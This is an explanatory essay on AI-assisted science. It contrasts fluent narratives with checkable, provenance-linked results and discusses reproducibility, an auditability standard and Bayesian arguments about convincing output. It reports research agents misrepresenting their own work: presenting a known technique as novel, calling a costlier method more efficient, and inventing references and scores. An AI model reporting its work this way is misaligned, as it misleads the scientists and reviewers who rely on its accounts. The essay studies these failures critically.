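# Checkable results and explanatory narratives in AI-assisted science

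## Two kinds of answer an AI can give a scientist

Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature, analyse data, run experiments and write up what they find. An AI system can answer them with an explanatory narrative, which is connected prose that explains why a result holds and that readers judge mainly by reading it. It can also give them a checkable result, which separates its claims and ties each one to evidence, code or a proof that somebody else can test. The difference has become more important as machines write more of the literature. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) argues that AI has reduced the effort of producing plausible papers far more than the effort of checking them.

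### From language model to research agent

Most of these systems are built around a large language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an AI model, trained on large amounts of text, that performs language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing units whenever the model makes a mistake. Over many examples, the network picks up patterns in the text without anyone writing them in by hand. Many newer models also produce intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The prose is usually fluent whether or not it is true, and models still produce hallucinations, which are inaccurate or misleading statements presented as fact.

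On its own, a language model only returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a memory, a web browser and a computer on which it can run programs, and by letting it work in a loop in which it plans a step, takes it, reads the outcome and plans the next. A research agent does scientific work in this way. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as a research agent only if it carries out at least one stage of research in which it, rather than a human, chooses the next action. By this definition, a chemist who asks a chatbot a series of questions and decides every step herself is not using a research agent.

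*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence that most agent designs share. The agent first breaks a broad objective into smaller tasks. For each task, it writes code or instructions for a machine, executes them, reads the error messages and tries again. The model then turns the logs, plots and retrieved papers into a report, and a reviewing agent criticises the draft. Because the reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer, it can confirm that the draft is consistent with itself and still miss that the experiment answered the wrong question.

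*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities that covers the whole process from research idea to reviewed paper. The system proposes ideas and discards any too similar to published work. It then writes and runs the code for an experiment, keeping notes in the style of a laboratory journal. It uses the notes and plots to fill in a conference paper template section by section, and an automated reviewer combines five separate reviews into a verdict. The team submitted three of the resulting papers to a 2025 conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. People selected the most promising outputs along the way but did not edit the papers.

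The AI Scientist runs its experiments only on computers, but other agents work with chemicals. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Coscientist, which researched, designed and executed a chemical reaction.

### One question, answered both ways

The following example is invented, and so are all its numbers. A chemist asks a research agent whether an additive raises the yield of a reaction, meaning the amount of product as a percentage of the most that the starting materials could give. The agent has a robotic bench, a library of papers and a computer. It does the work and returns this paragraph:

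> The additive raises the reaction's yield. Without it, particles of the metal catalyst clump together during the reaction, leaving less surface where the starting materials can meet. The additive coats the particles and keeps them apart, so the catalyst stays active through the final hour, when the reaction would otherwise stall. Earlier work on related reactions supports this explanation, and the additive is suitable for routine use.

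The agent could also have returned its answer as a record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Under the tested conditions, the additive raises the yield |
| Data file | `yields.csv`, with one row per run |
| Script | `compare_yields.py`, a standard two-sample comparison of means |
| Runs | 26 in total: 13 with the additive, 13 without |
| Excluded runs | Two, both with the additive; yields 61% and 63%; stated reason: stirrer fault |
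| Mean yield | 75.4% with the additive (11 runs), 71.3% without (13 runs); standard deviation 4.5 points in each group |
| Effect | 4.1 percentage points, 95% interval 0.3 to 7.9 |
| Source that disagrees | One paper, with page number, that found no gain with a similar catalyst |

The 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole experiment. Here the interval runs from almost zero to nearly eight points.

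The paragraph gives the chemist an idea of what may be happening in the flask that she can use. If clumping is the trouble, the additive should matter most late in the reaction and do little for a catalyst that dissolves completely and has no particles to clump. Both predictions are worth testing. She can also compare the explanation with what she already knows about the metal. But she can't learn from the paragraph whether the gain was four points or forty, how many runs it was based on, or which earlier work the agent had in mind. Nothing in it indicates that the agent looked for clumps, either. The agent may have measured yields, found a difference and then supplied a mechanism of the kind that chemistry papers usually contain.

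The record contains no mechanism, so it would be of little help to someone who wanted to know whether the additive will work in a different reaction. But the chemist can run the script on the data file and check whether it gives 4.1. She can read the paper that found no gain and decide whether its catalyst was similar enough to matter. She can also see that the two excluded runs both came from the additive group and had low yields. If she puts them back in, the effect shrinks to 2.0 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 6.6, and the data no longer rule out that the additive does nothing. The bench's log may show whether the stirrer failed. If it did, the agent was right to leave the runs out. If it did not, the claim is doubtful. A reader who had only the paragraph would not have known that any runs were excluded.

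### Provenance, reproduction and replication

The chemist looking for the stirrer log is asking about provenance, the record of where a claim, number or file came from and what happened to it on the way. The web standards body W3C, in its *PROV-Overview* (2013), defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing, which can be used to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. A complete history of the agent's actions might not be enough for her because, as Rasheed and colleagues point out, it shows which queries and programs the agent ran but may not show which piece of evidence supports which claim.

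Running the agent's script on the agent's data and getting 4.1 again is a reproduction. A second laboratory that mixes fresh chemicals and measures the yields again is attempting a replication. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) adopted these meanings after finding that disciplines used the two words in different and sometimes contradictory ways. Readers who move between fields may still encounter the older usages.

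The two tests support different conclusions. A reproduction should in many cases agree almost exactly with the original, but its success shows only that the number follows from the data and the code. If the instrument was badly calibrated, rerunning the code on its data would still give 4.1. A replication tests the claim itself, so a failure is harder to interpret. The National Academies stress that a result may fail to replicate even if nobody made a mistake. For example, if the additive stopped working in the second laboratory because the air there was more humid, the chemists would have learned something new about the reaction.

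Outsiders often lack the material they need even to reproduce a research agent's work. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. (A seed is the starting value for a program's random choices. Without it, the same code may take a different path.) The sample is small and comes mostly from computing research, where sharing files is easier than in a wet laboratory, so these figures give no reason to expect more sharing in other fields.

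### The ground between the two

The invented paragraph and the invented record are the ends of a range, and most real outputs lie between them. A good scientific paper contains both a story about why the result holds and the methods, data and statistics others need to test it. Ma wants to keep both but explicitly separate their roles, with the paper as the "narrative interface" and a separate structured document as the "verification interface". Some automated systems were already producing outputs close to the record end two decades ago. The "Robot Scientist" programme, which ran experiments on yeast, logged its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form. Ding and colleagues regard its claims as auditable by construction, meaning that outsiders could systematically test them against the material behind them.

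An output's form does not determine where it falls on the range. A sentence such as "over 24 runs the mean yield rose from 71.3% to 75.4%, and the data are in `yields.csv`" is prose, but anyone with the file can test it. A table can be entirely false, as it would be if the agent in the example had made up every yield in the file. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) checked 75 papers written by five research agents. One system's reported scores passed verification in only 42% of its papers, and the share of invented references reached 21% in the worst case. Scores and references look like the most checkable parts of a paper, but readers should not take their presence as a sign that someone has checked them.

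Even a genuine record does not establish that a claim is right. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) compares a record-keeping agent called XCIENTIST with other systems on three computational studies. XCIENTIST did better in every comparison, mostly because fewer of its claims were impossible to verify. Its records more often let a reader find and examine the support for a claim, but the claim could still be wrong.

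Reports by Kosmos, an agent from Edison Scientific, mix the two kinds of answer. Kosmos works on a dataset for up to twelve hours and then writes reports in connected prose, in which every statement cites either a published paper or the notebook of code behind an analysis. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of these reports and asked scientists to test each one by their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, so about a fifth failed despite having a citation. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but 57.9% for statements that combined the two into an interpretation. The exact figure for interpretations deserves little weight, because the percentages imply that there were only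 19 of them and the company that sells the system chose the reports. Still, lower accuracy is what one might expect for interpretation, the part of a report closest to explanation. A link to a notebook supports it least, since a notebook can show that two quantities move together without testing the proposed reason.

### What the question is

In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) describe the overarching goal of science as providing explanations of the natural world, then argue that verification must be the cornerstone of discovery with AI. The two views are compatible, and most scientists probably hold both. But the two aims compete when someone has to decide what to ask of an AI, because building a record and checking it both take effort.

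Whether someone needs the record, the explanation or both depends largely on their purpose. A plant manager deciding whether to buy the additive by the tonne needs to know whether the 4.1 points are real and will hold at a different scale, but may never care about clumping. A chemist who wants to design a better catalyst would find a correct mechanism far more useful than the 4.1 points, though a wrong one could waste a year of her work. A journal referee has to judge both the yield and the mechanism, and the evidence for the yield may not support the mechanism.

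## What makes a result checkable

Someone looking for the factors of 8051 by trying the prime numbers in order has to rule out 22 of them before reaching 83, but confirming the answer takes only one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. No known method lets an ordinary computer factor a well-chosen number of six hundred digits in a practical length of time, but the same computer can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second.

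Multiplying the factors also shows whether they are correct regardless of whether they came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a language model that is bad at arithmetic. A chemist who could test every claim this way would not need to trust her research agent. Her verification cost, meaning the time, skill and money needed to check a claim rather than produce it, would be close to zero.

### Which claims are easier to check than to find

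Some scientific claims can be checked directly. Typically they assert that something exists, and the person making the claim can show it: a counterexample to a conjecture, a faster program, or a passage in an old paper that reports the reaction. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an agent called AlphaEvolve that depends on such claims. The user supplies a problem written as code and a way to score solutions. AlphaEvolve generates many candidate algorithms, keeps those that score highest and uses them to generate new candidates. When the problem is to find a better material, such as a catalyst, the highest-scoring candidates are only leads, because someone still has to make the material and measure what it does.

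A claim that something does not exist is harder to confirm than to refute. If an agent reports that no earlier paper describes a reaction, one such paper is enough to refute the claim, but a reader who wants to confirm it has to repeat the search and may miss the same papers the agent missed. Rasheed and colleagues report that The AI Scientist presented micro-batching, a standard technique in training neural networks, as its own new idea. Its keyword search had not connected its wording to the field's terms for the technique.

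Much of experimental science consists of claims about averages and causes, for which the agent can't supply anything as easy to check as a factor of a number. In the invented yield experiment, the chemist can recalculate the 4.1-point gain in seconds, but to find out whether the additive caused it she needs more runs, each of which takes as much work as the earlier ones. Checking such a claim can take as long as finding it did, or far longer if an agent proposed it in a few minutes.

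### Kinds of check and what they cost

Formal proof gives the most certainty but applies to the narrowest range of claims. Once someone has written a proof in a formal language, a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step, and a successful check establishes that the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms. The check takes little computation, though writing the formal version may take a lot of work. This method can't be used for the additive, because no axioms determine what happens in a flask.

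Re-running code tests only the step from the data to the reported number, but it covers much more of science than formal proof does and costs little when the files are available. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, about the physicist Matthew Schwartz and his work with Anthropic's model Claude, mentions an AI "data editor" that checked the replication packages of 4,452 economics papers. (A replication package is the bundle of data and code behind a paper.)

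In everyday work, scientists often check code less thoroughly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites interviews with 14 scientists who programmed with AI. They mostly checked code by running it and inspecting the output, reading it line by line, or asking the tool to explain it. Inspecting the output would catch an impossible yield of 140%, but it would miss two swapped columns if the script still gave a believable 71%. Asking for an explanation produces more text from the same system whose work is in doubt. A better test is to run the script on made-up data with a known gain, such as five points, and see whether it returns that gain.

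An evidence link records the connection between a claim and the item said to support it. Tracing a claim to its source may take only minutes if the link leads to a particular passage, but takes much longer if it leads to a forty-page paper. Tracing establishes what the source reports, but the source may be wrong.

Many agents find papers by converting texts into lists of numbers and retrieving those whose numbers are closest to the claim's. A paper reporting that a treatment relieves a symptom and a paper reporting that it does not will use much the same words, so the agent may retrieve either one to support the same sentence. A system can then have a model judge whether each retrieved passage supports the claim, so Rasheed and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the problem a mathematical mismatch that larger models cannot repair. Their own measure of citation quality, described below,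 depends on such a judgement.

Repeating an experiment is slower, but it produces new evidence about the claim itself. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring (fibrosis). According to Google DeepMind, he picked two candidates based on his reading and decades of expertise, and its hypothesis-generating agent Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his showed any benefit, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to rank the expert against the agent, the company that built the agent chose which example to report, and results in cells may not hold in patients. Still, only the experiment could show that an experienced specialist's reasons for picking two drugs did not predict their effect on the cells.

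Expert judgement is quick to apply but takes years to acquire. It is less conclusive than an experiment, but it can catch answers to the wrong question, which the other checks miss. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), drawing on a feature in the journal *Nature*, reports that the biochemist Anna Pertl and a colleague asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein whose activity is uncontrolled in most cancers. They first spent almost an hour correcting the agent. It had mistaken certain protein clusters for the drug when they were the target, and it had assumed that the clusters always switch genes on, though some switch them off. Co-Scientist then read more than 700 papers and produced 108 strategies, of which it rejected 107. Without the correction, all 108 would have addressed a problem that did not exist, even though every citation in them could have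 been accurate.

Such judgement does not carry over well from one field to another. Schwartz admits that he can assess Claude's claims in his own field but tends simply to agree with it in unfamiliar ones. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. They asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for greater expertise, which suggests that they looked harder at those answers. The one-third figure is a poor measure of how often they checked, since a scientist can read an answer critically without replying.

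### Where checking stays slow

The best recent evidence on how this affects working scientists is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The study combined a survey of scientists with data from 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. The surveyed scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which went back into research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of the 637 respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

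The slowdown is worst where checking a result requires a physical experiment. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) interviewed Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study. Nearly a quarter of respondents said their constraint was physical experiments or data collection, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. A mathematician can check an AI's output by reviewing a proof, and a programmer can review code, but in physical fields, according to Gamble, checking the output means running the experiment. Checking then takes longer than finding, the reverse of factoring. An agent can name a candidate overnight, but a laboratory needs months to test it.

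Checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saving on checking its output. Many of them still save time overall. For example, someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that on checking gains more than five hours.

These are self-reports gathered by a company that sells AI, and because the scientists came from online panels, frequent users may be overrepresented. The backlog is also hard to interpret, because a long list of untested ideas does a laboratory little harm if most of them are not worth testing. Codreanu acknowledged to Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

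Even good ideas may not speed up a project much. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman considers a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. If the project lasts 100 weeks and AI makes that part a hundred times faster, five weeks shrink to a few hours, but the project still takes just over 95 weeks.

This arithmetic assumes a fixed amount of testing, which an agent that proposed better hypotheses might reduce. A team under José Penadés at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads resistance to antibiotics. Before they published, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which within two days returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's own first. In Google DeepMind's account, having that list at the start would have saved the team years. But Penadés could recognise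 the right answer because his team had already done the experiments. A laboratory that hadn't done them would have had only the agent's ranking to choose between the five, and would have needed the means to test them. Infobae reports that when Pertl repeated her MYC request with the time and budget of a doctoral student, Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis.

### Traceable, supported, reproducible, true

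Researchers may call a result "verified" after checking any one of four different properties. A claim is traceable if a reader can follow it back to a particular file, passage or run, and supported if that item gives good reason to accept it. It is reproducible if a rerun gives the same result, and true if the world is as the claim describes.

A claim can be traced to a source that does not support it. Rasheed and colleagues report that ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. A reader could find every cited paper and still learn nothing from them about the planned reaction.

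Results that depend on chance are often supported by evidence but not reproducible. Suppose an agent trains a small model to predict yields, tests it on data it had set aside, and logs an accuracy of 91%. The log supports the 91% figure. But if the agent did not save the seed, the next run may give 84%, and nobody can recreate the original model.

A result can also be reproducible and false. If the chemist's robot did all the runs with the additive in the morning, using freshly opened solvent, and all the runs without it in the afternoon, the script will return a gain of 4.1 points every time, but the fresh solvent may have produced the whole difference. A claim can also be true without having any other merit. The agent's paragraph about clumping particles could be right in every detail, even though it gives the reader nothing to trace.

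One case shows why it matters which of the four has failed. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) referred to a preprint that Aidan Toner-Rodgers of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had posted in November 2024. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT stated that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the veracity of the research. This does not mean the paper's conclusions were false. They might still be right, but they would need other evidence, because rerunning an analysis proves little if nobody can establish where the data came from.

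### The Auditable Autonomous Research standard

Rasheed and colleagues propose the Auditable Autonomous Research standard to measure some of these properties. By their definition, a research agent is auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The reviewers may use only the agent's output, the sources it cites and a provenance graph, which is a structured record connecting each claim to the sources and reasoning steps behind it. An agent fails if reviewers have to rerun its experiments or reconstruct its reasoning from logs.

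The AI Scientist failed in this way on a task meant to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more arithmetic operations and 18% more time, and its paper presented this as improved efficiency. Independent evaluators spent hours reading code and logs to find this out. Rasheed and colleagues compare that effort to doing the research by hand.

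The definition requires more than its rules can establish. Reading an output, its graph and its sources can show that a claim is traceable and supported, but showing that the additive works takes another experiment. Either every agent that makes claims about the physical world fails the standard, or "correct" has to mean "supported by the recorded evidence". The four measures that accompany the definition fit this weaker meaning.

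Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace:

> PCov = |{c ∈ C : π(c) is complete}| / |C|

C is the set of claims, vertical bars denote the number of members in a set, and π(c) is the path from sources through reasoning steps to claim c.

Provenance soundness is the share of citations that support what the agent cites them for:

> PSnd = (1 / |P|) × Σ 1[v(c, s) > τ], summed over every pair (c, s) in P

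P contains every pair in which claim c cites source s. The score v(c, s) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the claim follows from the source. The term in square brackets is 1 if the score is above a threshold τ, which may differ between fields, and 0 otherwise.

Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts in the evidence that the agent reports:

> CTran = |D| / |K|

K is the set of pairs of sources that contradict each other, and D is the set of pairs that the agent detected and disclosed.

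Audit effort is the average time that an expert needs per claim:

> AEff = (1 / |C_sample|) × Σ T_c, summed over the claims in a representative sample

T_c is the number of minutes it takes a specialist to verify claim c with the graph and the cited sources at hand.

Suppose an agent writes a report with 40 claims and links 32 of them to one source each. An expert finds that 24 of the links are sound. The report mentions two of the five real conflicts in the sources. The expert needs three hours to check all 40 claims, while redoing the work would take 30 hours.

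| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | 32 of 40 claims | 0.80 |
| Provenance soundness | 24 of 32 citations | 0.75 |
| Contradiction transparency | 2 of 5 conflicts | 0.40 |
| Audit effort | 180 minutes for 40 claims | 4.5 minutes per claim |

Only 24 of the 40 claims, or 60%, have a sound link, which is lower than either the coverage of 0.80 or the soundness of 0.75 suggests. The average audit effort also makes the report seem easier to check than it is, because eight claims have no link and the expert cannot verify them from the graph however long she spends.

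Whether three hours of checking against 30 passes the test depends on what E_generate means. If it is the effort of redoing the research, checking takes a tenth as long, which is probably low enough, though Rasheed and colleagues set no threshold. If it is the agent's own effort and the agent finished in 20 minutes, checking took nine times as long as generating, and the agent fails. An agent would then become less auditable simply by working faster. Rasheed and colleagues' remarks about the evaluators' hours suggest that they mean the effort of redoing the work, and their definition would be better if it said so.

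Contradiction transparency has a more serious weakness. Somebody has to compare the sources to know that there are five conflicts, and 20 sources make 190 pairs. K also covers only the sources that the agent retrieved, so an agent could score well by reading narrowly. If the agent in the yield example had never found the paper that reported no gain, the omission would not have lowered its score.

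Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with an example that compares two designs on one question. Tracing every claim raises all three proportions to 1.0, which explains the formulas but is not a trial on working agents. They argue convincingly that such records will still be necessary with better models, because a reader of a correct synthesis of dozens of papers still needs to know which paper supports which claim. They answer complaints about delay by saying that a little checking during the writing saves much more time later, which is plausible but needs to be measured.

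### Validity, novelty and significance

Ma divides a journal referee's work into judging validity, novelty and significance. Validity is whether the evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning support the claims. Novelty is whether the result is new to the field, and significance is whether it matters and to whom. Coverage and soundness measure parts of validity and have no bearing on novelty or significance.

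Ma concentrates on validity partly because judging it takes so much work. A referee may form a first impression of novelty and significance from an abstract, a figure and a knowledge of the field. To judge validity, she has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, work out the unstated assumptions, and decide whether the methods suit the question. In a prose paper, a claim may appear in slightly different forms in the abstract and the conclusion, while a limitation that undermines it appears elsewhere. Every careful reader has to work out again how these pieces fit together, although the author already knew.

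Ma argues for a structured record, such as a graph of claims and evidence, because it would reduce that repetition. Suppose that making one takes an author ten hours and saves each careful reader two. Five readers would save as much time as the author spent, while three would leave a net loss. Ma acknowledges that the saving is still a hypothesis, and accepts the objection that empirical work also needs reproduction, which no arrangement of the argument can replace.

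Structure helps less with checking novelty and significance, because the evidence is mostly outside the document. Whether micro-batching is new depends on what other people have published, and a perfectly organised paper by The AI Scientist would have contained the same mistake. Listing the databases and search terms that the agent used can help a little, since a specialist who already knows the right term can notice that it is missing.

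A record is even less useful for judging a result's significance. Schwartz found that Claude's results were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, NDTV Profit reports. An ecologist told him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", and then helped him turn it into a better model.

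## What a convincing explanation tells its reader

A scientist who can't check a claim usually has to go by how convincing the paper is. This was more reasonable when a convincing paper was hard to write without doing the work. Someone who had never run the experiment would have had to invent a plausible method, consistent numbers, and answers to the questions a specialist would ask. Few people had both the skill and a reason to do that. A language model can write such a paper in minutes, whether or not anyone ran the experiment.

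### How much evidence a convincing paper provides

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, treat the change as a problem in probability. Let T mean that a piece of research achieves what it claims, and C that it convinces the people who judge it. Readers can observe C, but they want to know T. Bayes's theorem connects the two (¬ means "not", and Pr(C | T) is the probability of C if T holds):

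> Pr(T | C) / Pr(¬T | C) = [Pr(T) / Pr(¬T)] × [Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | ¬T)]

The left side is the odds that the research is sound once it has convinced its readers. These equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the last bracket, the likelihood ratio, which measures how much evidence the convincing appearance provides. If sound and unsound research are equally likely to convince, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

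Most sound work looks convincing, so the numerator of the ratio is usually close to 1, and the ratio depends mainly on the denominator, the probability that unsound work also convinces people. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative AI raises this probability. Developers train language models to produce text that people find fluent and plausible. This training rewards truth only indirectly unless it includes some way of checking the output.

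Suppose that the editors of an imaginary journal receive 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true, and that 90% of the true claims look convincing. How much the editors learn by reading depends on how many of the 800 false claims look convincing as well:

| | If 10% of false claims look convincing | If 80% do |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that look convincing | 180 | 180 |
| False claims that look convincing | 80 | 640 |
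| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1.125 |
| Share of convincing claims that are true | 69% | 22% |
| Share that are true after a further check | 98% | 84% |

If 10% of false claims are convincing, the editors learn a lot from reading, because a convincing claim is true 69% of the time. If 80% of false claims are convincing, that figure falls to 22%, hardly better than the 20% they would get by picking claims at random.

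In the last row, the editors then apply a check that 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones pass. The check has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises the share of claims that are true from 22% to 84%. If the editors had applied it to all 1,000 claims without reading any, 83% of those that passed would have been true, so nearly all the evidence comes from the check. The editors are still worse off than when false claims rarely looked convincing, because they must run the check 820 times instead of 260, and 32 false claims pass it instead of four.

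The 84% figure also holds only if a false claim's convincing appearance does not help it pass the check. If the editors asked a second language model whether each paper seemed sound, the same fluent prose might make that model more likely to pass false claims. If it passed 40% of the convincing false claims rather than 5%, only 40% of the claims that passed would be true. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn against using a model as the judge when it shares the generator's blind spots and is given only the finished output.

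They use the name phantom evidence for the difference between the evidence a reader thinks she has and the evidence she actually has. In their account, she is impressed because the output seems to be one success among a large number N of possibilities, so she puts the chance of a false success at 1/N. On a logarithmic scale, her overestimate is:

> Δ = log(N × Pr(C | ¬T))

If a reader imagines a million possibilities, but one unsound output in 50 would have convinced her, she overestimates the likelihood ratio by a factor of 20,000. Few readers have a particular number of possibilities, N, in mind, and Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that Δ has a value only relative to an assumed baseline. The likelihood ratio does not involve N, so the main argument does not depend on it.

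Kamitani and Shirakawa's worked example comes, as they acknowledge, from their own earlier work, which tries to reconstruct what a person is looking at from brain activity. An image generator draws the final picture, and it will draw a realistic one even if the brain signal contributes almost nothing. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, the likelihood ratio of realism is only 1.06. If the judges instead test whether the reconstruction identifies the right image among 100 candidates, perhaps 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones would pass, which gives a ratio of 90. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the same picture can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how the judges test it.

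Rewriting a result cannot add evidence. Once an experiment has ended, everything it can reveal about the world is in the recorded data, and a graph or paper made from them can preserve that information or lose some of it. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. In the invented yield experiment, a better paragraph about clumping particles would not make the additive more likely to work, although it might help the chemist see something her data already contained.

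### Whether cost really was a filter

Ma explains the change by comparing the effort of producing a paper with the effort of checking it. Producing a plausible paper used to take enough effort to keep out much unreliable work, AI has made it easy, and checking a paper has not become easier to a comparable degree. Ma points out that the conclusion needs all three premises because it is about the ratio between the two kinds of effort. If checking had become equally easy, a large number of plausible papers would do much less harm.

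As Ma says, the effort of writing a paper can only have been a rough filter. It discouraged people from writing papers without doing any work, but a team could spend three years on an experiment and still be wrong. Kamitani and Shirakawa relate their argument to John Ioannidis's 2005 claim that most published research findings are false, which came long before language models could have been the cause. The 10% figure in the invented example may therefore make the past look better than it was. Making papers easy to generate mostly adds papers that nobody worked on, and has less effect on honest mistakes, which already looked convincing because competent people had made them.

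The evidence that AI has made scientific writing easier to produce is stronger. According to Ma, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv began requiring survey articles to pass peer review first in October 2025, because generative AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. Ma also cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. In laboratory science, inventing a table of yields takes almost no effort, while an honest experiment takes about as much as before, and a reader may not be able to tell invented yields from real ones.

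These facts concern the volume of AI-written text, but the likelihood argument depends on the share of unsound papers that convince a careful reader, which is much harder to find. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which blinded reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones. If 32% of false claims convinced the imaginary editors, 41% of the convincing claims would be true, well below 69% but well above 22%. The experiment is only a loose guide, because models have improved a great deal since 2023, when it was published, and because a full paper gives a reader more to doubt than an abstract does.

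Ma's third premise, that checking has not become much easier, holds better for laboratory experiments than for code or formal proofs. For manuscripts, Ma cites benchmarks in which automated checkers found far too few of the significant errors to serve as a filter. Ma doubts that better AI alone would solve the problem, partly because paper mills and careless authors would go on using whatever gets past the existing filters. This reason is persuasive as long as papers can pass the filters by being plausible. Ma also argues that someone has to apply a verifier to each paper separately. This reason is weaker, because a generator also produces papers one at a time, and a verifier that took little effort to run could check every submission. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that their own argument is weaker where independent checking is easy.

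Experienced referees can often still recognise bad work by reading it. Anna Pertl, for example, corrected Co-Scientist's mistakes about MYC without an experiment. In the likelihood argument, such a reader has a low Pr(C | ¬T). If only 20% of false claims convinced the editors, 53% of the convincing claims would be true, so expert reading would still help a good deal. How convincing a paper is depends partly on who reads it, and a journal could measure its referees' error rate by sending them papers with planted mistakes.

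Referees may find this harder to keep up, though. They recognise bad work partly by signs such as a garbled method or ignorance of the literature, which a language model can remove without improving the work. Authors can also produce many versions of a paper. Suppose that an expert would accept only 2% of false papers, and that 92% of the papers she accepts are true. If each dishonest author generates 20 versions and submits the one most likely to succeed, the chance that at least one would convince her rises to about a third, assuming that the versions succeed or fail independently. The share of true papers among those she accepts then falls to about 40%. Kamitani and Shirakawa call this selection. Researchers were already trying many analyses and reporting the best one before language models existed, but each attempt took longer.

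Software that detects AI-written text does not resolve the objection either. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that it identifies where a text came from, not whether the text is true.

### Feeling that one understands

A reader may also finish an explanation believing that she understands the subject, when she could not use what she has read or explain it to anyone else. The argument so far has left out this kind of error, because it assumed that a reader who knew the right probabilities would judge correctly. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes three such errors that AI could encourage among scientists.

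The best established illusion of understanding is the illusion of explanatory depth, a term from the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. People who have it believe they understand how something works more deeply than they do. Messeri and Crockett report that the illusion is stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories. This is likely because gaps in other kinds of knowledge are easier to notice. Someone who does not know the capital of Peru finds out when she tries to name it, but she may feel sure she knows how a lock works until someone asks her what moves when the key turns.

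People can also feel that they understand something because others do. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett describe, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although they had no reason to. Other studies found that people who search the internet for explanations mistake access to information for their own knowledge, and that students who answer test questions with AI help overestimate what they know. The chemist in the invented example might similarly read the agent's paragraph and feel that she understands why the catalyst stalls, when she could only repeat the word "clumping".

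Checkable results can cause this illusion too. Suppose a model predicts a reaction's yield with 97% accuracy on new data. Anyone with the data can confirm that figure, but the model may have reached it through patterns that have little to do with the chemistry. A scientist who treats the model as an account of how the reaction works commits what Messeri and Crockett call the prediction–explanation fallacy. They also report that people tend to find quantitative explanations satisfying, and that people can feel satisfied with an explanation without understanding it. A table of numbers may therefore make readers overconfident, as fluent prose can.

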